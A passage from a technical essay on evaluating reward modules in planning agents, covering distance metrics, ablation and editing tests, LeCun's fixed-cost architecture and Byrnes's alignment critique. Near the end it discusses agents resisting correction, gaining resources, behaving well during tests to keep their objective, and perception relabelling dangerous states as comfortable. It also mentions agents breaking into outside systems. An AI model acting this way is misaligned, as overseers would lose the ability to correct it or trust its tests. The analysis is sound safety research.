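2. Divide the resulting table by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares, so that scale no longer matters.
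3. Measure the distance between the two tables.

If the policy is "always move right", the true rewards give V(1) = 0.9 and V(2) = 1, and step 1 turns them into 0, −0.09, 0 and −0.19, which are the shaped rewards. The policy earns nothing under the shaped rewards, so V is 0 everywhere and step 1 leaves them unchanged. The two results are identical, so the distance is again 0.

With the wall-bonus module, V(1) and V(2) are still 0.9 and 1, but pushing against the wall now gets 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.11, where the true reward gives −0.09. This change of sign is the error that matters. After both sets of values are divided by their size and the distance between them is halved so that it runs from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.46. A different fixed policy would change this number, but the shaped module's distance would remain 0.

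*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the halved scale and describes 0 as the same ranking of policies, 1 as the opposite ranking and about 0.5 as unrelated. The 0.5 seems too low, because unrelated tables are roughly at right angles, and two tables of size 1 at right angles are √2 apart, which halves to about 0.71.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way, and that it gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss. EPIC gives no such lower bound, so two rewards can have a nonzero EPIC distance even if they rank policies identically in every environment. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the reward actually lost, compared with 0.856 for the STARC version above.

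In large environments, the distance between two rewards must be estimated by sampling, which makes its absolute value unreliable. For a simulated robot arm, on a scale from 0 to 2, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. They estimated 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order was right, so a tester can compare a module's distance with those of reference rewards like these, but a single value means little on its own.

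### When the environment changes

A metric that ignores shaping can miss a failure that appears only under new dynamics. Suppose the shaped module stores one number for each cell and button, and someone swaps the controls in cell 1. The agent then pushes against the wall forever. The STARC distance between the stored true and shaped tables is 0 with the original controls and 0.24 with the swapped ones. Skalse and colleagues therefore advise computing the distance with the transitions of the environment where the reward will be used, but a tester may not know them in advance.

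EPIC does better here, giving these stored tables a distance of 0.29 even before the swap, because it checks whether the difference between them would count as shaping whatever the transitions are. Its earlier distance of 0 was for modules that compute rewards from the two cells, and a shaped module of that kind still works after the swap. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example with two rewards for a small grid. The best routes under the two rewards are the same if every move succeeds but differ if the agent can slip off a cliff, and EPIC gives the rewards a distance of 0.27.

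A very small distance, measured over varied transitions, is good evidence that a competent planner would pursue the true goal with this module. It isn't evidence that people can interpret the module, since the shaped table also has a very small distance but shows no reward at the goal. A large distance means the module is unsuitable for other planners, though its own agent may still perform well if the module's error compensates for a fault in the transition model or the search.

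### Searching for the largest errors

A reward module's average error is a poor guide to how well it will work in a planner, because the planner selects plans with high predicted reward, and some of those predictions are high by mistake. Suppose 1,000 possible plans all have a true reward of 0, and the module's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The plan it scores highest will typically have a predicted reward of about 0.32. Yu and colleagues propose measuring this effect in world models as an "exploitability gap" and find that recent work on video-generating models rarely reports it.

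Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" to demonstrate the problem. It equals the true reward almost everywhere in the maze with the wall, but is larger near one false goal in a place that agents seldom visit. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random movements and 0.00005 on an expert's movements. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of the two, in which the agent got past the wall and then wandered. An agent trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, about as bad as the return from the worst learned reward.

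A tester with a simulator can find where the module overestimates reward by searching for action sequences that maximise the predicted reward minus the true reward. Searching over actions is better than searching over latent states, because an optimiser can easily find a latent state that corresponds to no real situation. Without a simulator, people can label what the search finds, as in Reddy and colleagues' method. It is sensible to start with unfamiliar actions, on which He and colleagues found MuZero's model least accurate.

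Tests should also search for places where the module's output is far too low. The planner avoids these places, so ordinary use never exposes the error.

One large error in a situation the agent can reach is enough to show that the module is unsafe to plan with. If a search finds no such error, the strength of the evidence that the module is safe depends on how thorough the search was.

### Does the agent's choice depend on the module?

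A tester can use ablation or intervention to find out whether a reward module influences the agent's behaviour. In ablation, the tester removes the module's contribution, for example by setting its outputs to 0. In intervention, the tester changes the outputs in a chosen way and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Accuracy tests can't show this influence because they don't measure the agent's actions.

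The result of ablating a reward module can depend heavily on which states the tester checks. Suppose a corridor agent looks one step ahead and has correct stored values, and all its rewards are set to 0. In cell 2, moving right scores 0 and moving left scores 0.81, so the agent turns around. In cell 1, moving right still scores 0.9 and moving left 0.81, so the agent still moves right. In a corridor of 100 cells, the ablation would change the agent's move in only one cell, because the value module already encodes the goal. A tester who sampled a few cells would probably conclude that the reward module does nothing.

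Other paths that bypass the reward module can mislead in similar ways. If a value iteration network's final layer also receives the observation, even an accurate reward map may have little effect on the chosen move. One could test this by giving the final layer the observation from one situation and the action values from another, then checking which situation the move fits.

In MuZero, the policy prior can keep the search from ever trying the action whose reward the tester changed. MuZero picks its move with probabilities that depend on how often the search visited each action (He et al.), so a tester should record the visit counts as well as the move. If the search never visited the changed action, the experiment hasn't tested the reward head. Giving all actions the same prior and running more simulations avoids this problem, but the search then also tries actions for which the rest of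 the model is unreliable.

Replacing a model's activations can fail to change its action even when the action depends on the information being replaced. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on pairs of situations that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. No action was best in both situations of a pair, and the model chose a best action in each, so its choices depended on those positions. Yet copying activations from one situation into the other, one layer at a time, didn't change the action in any of 456 attempts. Several layers probably carried the information, so replacing one left the others intact.

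If ablating the module changes the agent's behaviour, the module influences behaviour in those situations. This doesn't mean that its outputs are rewards, because damaging almost any working part changes behaviour. If the ablation changes nothing, this shows only that the agent didn't need the module in those situations.

### Interventions on networks that learned to plan

The most detailed published interventions on planning agents were done on agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These agents use the type of recurrent network that outperformed ATreeC in Guez and colleagues' tests. Because this network has no designated planner or reward module, researchers first had to find the parts that hold its plans.

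Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the network's plans from its activations. For each square, one probe predicts whether and from which direction the agent will step onto it, and another predicts whether and in which direction the agent will push a box off it. To test whether these plans cause the network's moves, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then changed the network's activations, adding the pattern for "never" at squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

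| Intervention on the network's last layer | Probe's patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns are an important control. Their success rates at redirecting the agent had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so beating a single random pattern would have been weak evidence.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a network of the same type stores its plan in "path channels", each a grid of numbers that mostly represents moves in one direction. They ablated channels by erasing only what each had carried over from earlier steps and recomputing the rest, which keeps the activations close to normal. Ablating the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and ablating the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal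 numbers of channels, they also ablated a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to make the network take a different move by changing the channels directly. Changing the channels for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe to make the change. For agent movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a probe can predict behaviour well and still be a poor tool for changing it. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

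The task subtracts 0.1 for every step, and the network tends to take short routes, as expected. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels, which they compare to action values, don't reflect the length of a plan. The network takes short routes because it extends its candidate paths a few squares at a time, and the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other. An observer trying to read the reward from these channels would find no step penalty and might wrongly predict that the network doesn't favor short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths.

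These experiments change the network's plan while leaving its goal the same. In Bush and colleagues' test, the network still pushed every box onto a target. The experiments show that people can find a part of the network with strong influence and use it to steer the agent, which is a weaker form of control than giving the agent a new goal.

### Swapping in a new reward

A test of editability replaces the module's output with a new reward and checks whether the agent pursues the new goal. The tester should work out the expected behaviour beforehand by planning exactly with the new reward and the true transitions. Otherwise the tester can too easily interpret whatever the agent does as pursuit of the new goal.

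Naderi and colleagues followed this practice in their study of a value function in Crafter, though they edited game states rather than rewards. They first stated which version of a state should have the highest value, then counted how often it did. A state with iron and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it ranked above the versions without one or both in 87.67% of cases, and a ripe plant ranked above an unripe one in 99.31%. In the diamond test, they left out states where the agent lacked an iron pickaxe but had the materials to make one, because the diamond might still have been valuable there.

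A correct edit can fail because the value module is out of date. The one-step corridor agent failed this way when a bonus of 0.05 for pushing against the wall replaced the goal's reward. Under the new reward, pushing is optimal whatever the size of the bonus, but with the old values the agent pushes only if the bonus is above 0.09. Trying several sizes would reveal this threshold, while a tester who tried only a bonus of 1 would see a perfect result.

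If the same agent looks two steps ahead and the bonus is again 0.05, its best plan from cell 1 is to push once and then move to cell 2, which is worth 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86. After each push it replans and chooses the same plan, so it pushes forever. This is the expected behaviour, but the bonus doesn't cause it. With a bonus of 0, pushing and then moving right is worth 0.81, while the best plan that starts by moving right is worth 0.729, so the agent still pushes. Only a control that removes the goal's reward without adding the bonus would show this.

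When an edit fails, the tester can find the cause by replacing other parts one at a time. With values recomputed for the new reward (0.5 for cell 1 and 0.45 for cell 2), the one-step agent scores pushing at 0.5 and moving right at 0.405. It then stays at the wall as intended, so the edited reward module did not cause the failure. If correct values don't help, the transition model may be at fault, as when a more valuable goal led the value iteration network to move into a wall.

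The planner itself can also cause failures. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner that scores predicted states by their distance from a goal can get stuck even if its predictions are perfect. When the planners were given a nearby target from recorded experience, they reached goals they otherwise missed, with no change to the models or the planners.

Passing one swap shows that the module is editable for that goal. Passing many different swaps shows more, and some of it concerns the transition model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, anyone can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. The error for a transition with probability P is at most:

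√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible one. With n = 51, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11. Goals that the agent can reach in a single step give no such guarantee, so a tester should include swaps that require long sequences. The theorem doesn't show where in the agent this knowledge is. An agent could pass every swap with a wrong labelled transition model if the rest of the agent compensates for it.

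## What does an explicit reward module offer for AI safety?

If designers know which part of an agent holds its objective, they could in principle read the objective before the agent acts, correct it if it is wrong, and set limits on it. With a network that maps observations straight to actions, they would first have to find its goals, which may not be located in any one part of the network.

Safety limits are most dependable when the planner handles them separately from reward. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers risks and defences for agents that plan with learned models, recommends distinguishing reward, safety cost and constraint. A simple constrained planner maximises expected return while keeping expected safety cost within a limit. Suppose the limit is 2. A risky route has a return of 10 and a safety cost of 3, and a safe route has a return of 7 and a safety cost of 1.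 The planner takes the safe route, and would do so even if the risky one returned 1,000. A planner that subtracted safety cost from return would take the risky route, because 10 − 3 is more than 7 − 1.

A limit on expected cost can still permit a 1% chance of a disaster with a cost of 100, since this adds only 1 to the expected cost. Designers can limit the probability of a violation instead, but this requires reliable probability estimates. Both limits depend on the part of the agent that predicts cost. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, the safety claims for existing planners hold only if the learned costs and latent states are accurate and the benchmark constraints match real hazards.

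### LeCun's fixed cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent whose behaviour comes from a cost module that designers build by hand. The paper sets out a vision rather than a tested system. These are the main parts:

- Perception turns observations into a latent state, s.
- The world model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to.
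- The intrinsic cost outputs a number for how bad a state is at that moment. For a robot, it might rise with a low battery, overheating or a heavy blow.
- The critic predicts future intrinsic costs.
- The actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the task.

A cost is a negative reward, so the intrinsic cost is this agent's reward module and the critic is its value module. Training changes the critic but never the intrinsic cost, which LeCun wants to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

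The critic learns from a memory of past states and their costs. In the simplest version, it takes the state at time τ and predicts the intrinsic cost a little later, at τ + δ. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction, much as a reward loss trains a reward head to predict observed rewards.

Each module is a weighted sum of smaller terms, and the planner adds the two together:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

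Here the ICᵢ are the intrinsic terms and the TCⱼ are the critic's. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the intrinsic cost is not completely fixed. If the configurator gives the overheating term a weight of 0, that term no longer affects any plan, even though its formula is unchanged.

Summing the costs also lets other costs outweigh a constraint. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the intrinsic costs. If a violation adds 5 to the total cost and avoiding it would add 6, the planner commits the violation.

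The agent can also act without using the world model or the cost. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a policy network to imitate its planned actions. In what the paper calls Mode-1, this policy chooses actions directly from the latent state. As with Dreamer's actor, a new cost would affect this policy only after further training.

LeCun rules out any change to the intrinsic cost, whether through learning or external modification. This would protect it from tampering but, taken literally, would also stop people from correcting a mistake in it once the agent is in use.

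### Goal images in place of drives

Later planners in this line of work mostly take their objective from a goal image. They use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict latent states instead of pixels. They plan by searching for actions whose predicted latent states minimise a goal-dependent cost (*VJEPA*, 2026). One of them, V-JEPA 2-AC (2025), plans from goal images on real robots (*Traj-LeWM*, 2026). LeCun co-authored another, DINO-WM, which *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) cites.

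*Progress-JEPA* (2026) points out that the cost is usually just the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal image's latent state. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives a typical formula. The encoder divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 1,280 numbers, and the cost is the average squared difference between the two states over all these numbers. The encoder and world model stay fixed in all the paper's experiments.

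This makes the goal very easy to change, since a person only has to supply a new picture. It's harder to tell which outcomes will have a low cost. Suppose the object the robot should move fills two patches, and leaving it in the wrong place gives a squared error of 1 for every number in them. The cost rises by 2/256, or about 0.008. A change in lighting that adds 0.01 to every squared error raises the cost more. The cost also depends only on the final predicted state, so damage along the way doesn't raise it unless it shows in that state.

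Some newer versions train the distance or the cost instead of keeping it fixed. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that distance approximates the negative of a value function. This improved planning, especially with a more flexible measure of distance, but the distance then represents expected future cost instead of the difference between two pictures. *Traj-LeWM* learns a cost over whole predicted trajectories, and that cost also shapes the shared encoder during training.

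In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun again called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and contrasted them with language models, which rely on fine-tuning. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss planning as a search for actions that lead to a specified target state, and LeCun expects people to keep directing AI systems even if those systems become better at solving individual problems.

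Several AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the agents had done what people asked and blamed badly designed sandboxes. His remarks are more about architecture and containment than about what the cost function should include.

### Nobody knows how to write a safe cost

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that LeCun's architecture could lead to controllable AI, but only if someone finds an intrinsic cost that makes it controllable. He considers working out what that cost should contain the hard part.

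Byrnes first objects to some of the drives LeCun suggests. An agent that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to take control of its power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. This is instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain resources, keep running and prevent changes to its goals. Removing that drive wouldn't be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same reasons.

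LeCun also suggests social drives, such as a lower cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby people. He describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how to implement them. In his version, people would rate video frames on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is in joy or in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and designers would freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines that the frozen network might give an excellent score to a scene in which the agent straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin so that they praise it constantly.

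A better questionnaire could exclude that scene. Byrnes argues more generally that the agent's own planning seeks out errors in the score, and that this happens in two places. The frozen network has to judge situations unlike any that people rated, a problem that resembles the false goal in Gleave and colleagues' "Mirage" reward. The critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried, which resembles the errors MuZero's value module makes on rarely taken actions.

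One commenter proposed building the score from a model trained on large amounts of video to predict how a typical person would feel. Byrnes replied that designers would naturally start from a pretrained model, but that this isn't the hard part. Asking people to judge the plans a search finds, as Reddy and colleagues did, targets the problem more directly, but their simulated users always knew which states were unsafe, and real people may not be able to tell whether a plan for a new technology is safe.

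Byrnes allows that a safe cost may be possible, because some mechanism produces kindness in humans, though that mechanism might depend on growing up with a human body among other people. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out a safe cost before the rest of the architecture, so that they don't learn to build capable, selfish agents first.

### Can a fixed cost read changing latent states?

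Another commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives latent states, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make generalisation somewhat easier but thought it could make labelling much harder. A latent state may reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it. If a person feels physically well but is in distress, the right label could depend on whether the agent is attending to the wellness or the distress, and people can't tell which from the numbers in the latent state.

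Byrnes then asked how an immutable module can read latent states that keep changing as the agent learns. As the rotated corridor states showed, the meaning of a frozen module's output can change when the encoder changes. In LeCun's design, this could also happen because gradients of the cost can flow back into perception. If designers let those gradients train perception, it could learn to lower the cost by representing a dangerous state as a comfortable one, without any change in the world or the cost module.

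One commenter in the discussion proposed treating immutability as very slow learning. Designers would revise the cost between versions of the agent and slow the world model's learning so that people and monitoring tools could keep up. The commenter thought the model's higher levels might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time. This would protect the meaning of the cost but give up much of the benefit of an agent that learns from experience.

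Some terms of the cost function can use sensor readings directly, which is simpler than computing them from a latent state. A battery term, for example, can use the measured voltage. This works only for the present moment. To plan, the agent needs the voltage that its actions would lead to, which the world model has to predict. A term for people's welfare can't use this approach even for the present, because no sensor measures welfare.

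### What the labels are good for

Byrnes argues that it helps to know where a system stores its world model and its value function, and how training updates each one, even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside them. Researchers can then consider interventions that wouldn't make sense for a single undivided network. For example, with good enough tools for interpreting the critic, they could compare the outcomes it rates highly with what people want, and wouldn't have to rely on a perfect intrinsic cost.

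A commenter replied that the labels are confusing because the actor and the critic probably each contain some knowledge of the world and some ability to plan, and values can leak into the world model unless designers prevent it. The commenter therefore recommended ignoring the labels and looking at the architecture and training methods.

Byrnes answered that the argument about danger does not depend on the functions' names. If the reward function were called "function #5829" and the value function "function #6241", one could still explain step by step why the agent would turn against people. In the failure that worries Byrnes most, the world model and the critic both work as intended, and the resulting plan is harmful. Byrnes considers a hidden planner inside the world model unlikely in this kind of agent, and thinks designers could guard against it.

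This reply supports the argument about danger better than it supports the labels. An agent can be dangerous without any leakage, but the interventions Byrnes hopes for depend on how much leakage there is. The evidence from small planners mostly supports the commenter on this point. Value iteration networks store facts about walls in the reward map, and QMDP-Net's planner and filter learned different transitions for the same robot. The labels still helped researchers find these distortions by indicating which part to examine and what it should have contained.

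The commenter later agreed that the first problem to solve is a reward that doesn't match human values, but added that training can also fail in two ordinary ways. The critic may not learn the true value function, and the actor may not learn to take the actions the critic rates highly.

### Three failures and inner alignment

An agent with a reward module can go wrong in three ways, and they respond differently when people correct the module:

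| Failure | Example in the corridor | Effect of correcting the module |
|---|---|---|
| Bad objective | The designer mistakenly rewards pushing against the wall, and the module reports this reward accurately | Fixes the problem, once the values and policy catch up |
| Drifted module | The module outputs −0.09 for a push to make up for a wrong transition model | Can make the agent worse unless someone also corrects the transition model |
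| Bypassed module | The rewards are accurate, but a separate policy outputs "right" in every cell | None |

Researchers often divide alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is how well the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment is how well the trained system's own goals match that objective. Byrnes defines an agent with LeCun's architecture as inner-aligned if plans appeal to it to the extent that they lead to low intrinsic cost.

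A drifted or bypassed reward module is not necessarily an inner alignment failure. A wall penalty in a value iteration network misrepresents the reward but still helps the agent do what it was trained to do. The penalty becomes an inner failure if it makes the agent pursue the wrong goal, as when a more valuable goal led the planner into the wall. Similarly, MuZero can choose good moves through its policy prior without using the reward head, and its goals match the training objective as long as those moves remain good.

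An agent can therefore be inner aligned even if people can't read its reward module. If the module is readable and accurate but has no influence on the agent, the agent may be pursuing something else, and inspecting the module would give people false confidence.

### From small planners to larger agents

The experiments on small planners provide evidence mainly about drift and bypass. They provide little evidence about bad objectives, because the researchers chose tasks whose reward can be written in a line or two.

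The same ambiguity lets a reward module drift in an agent of any size, but the amount of drift may differ. The experiments are a guide to larger agents only if those agents plan with their reward modules and training can change either the module or the latent states it reads. Their planners must also have weaknesses that a wrong reward can offset. Sorg and colleagues found that the incentive to use a wrong reward disappeared once the search reached far enough, so the module might drift less in agents with better planners. But better planners would also be better at finding the module's rare errors.

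The encouraging results may be harder to apply to agents meant to promote human welfare. Reward losses seem to keep reward modules fairly accurate in familiar situations, but the agents in those experiments received the true reward at every step. No environment supplies a number for human welfare, so designers would have to train the module on people's ratings. The reward loss would keep the module from drifting away from those ratings, but a module that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce every mistake in them, leaving the agent with a bad objective.

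Many current agents don't have a reward module to test. LeCun said in the Brown lecture that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. Whether or not he is right, agents built on language models usually choose actions without a separate module that scores predicted states, so results about labelled reward modules apply to them only loosely.

Small planners also can't resist a correction. When someone edits the corridor agent's rewards, its world model doesn't represent the edit or the person making it. If Byrnes is right about instrumental convergence, a capable agent that foresaw the edit could have a reason to prevent it, and might behave well during a test to keep its current objective. Editing experiments on small planners can't test for this.
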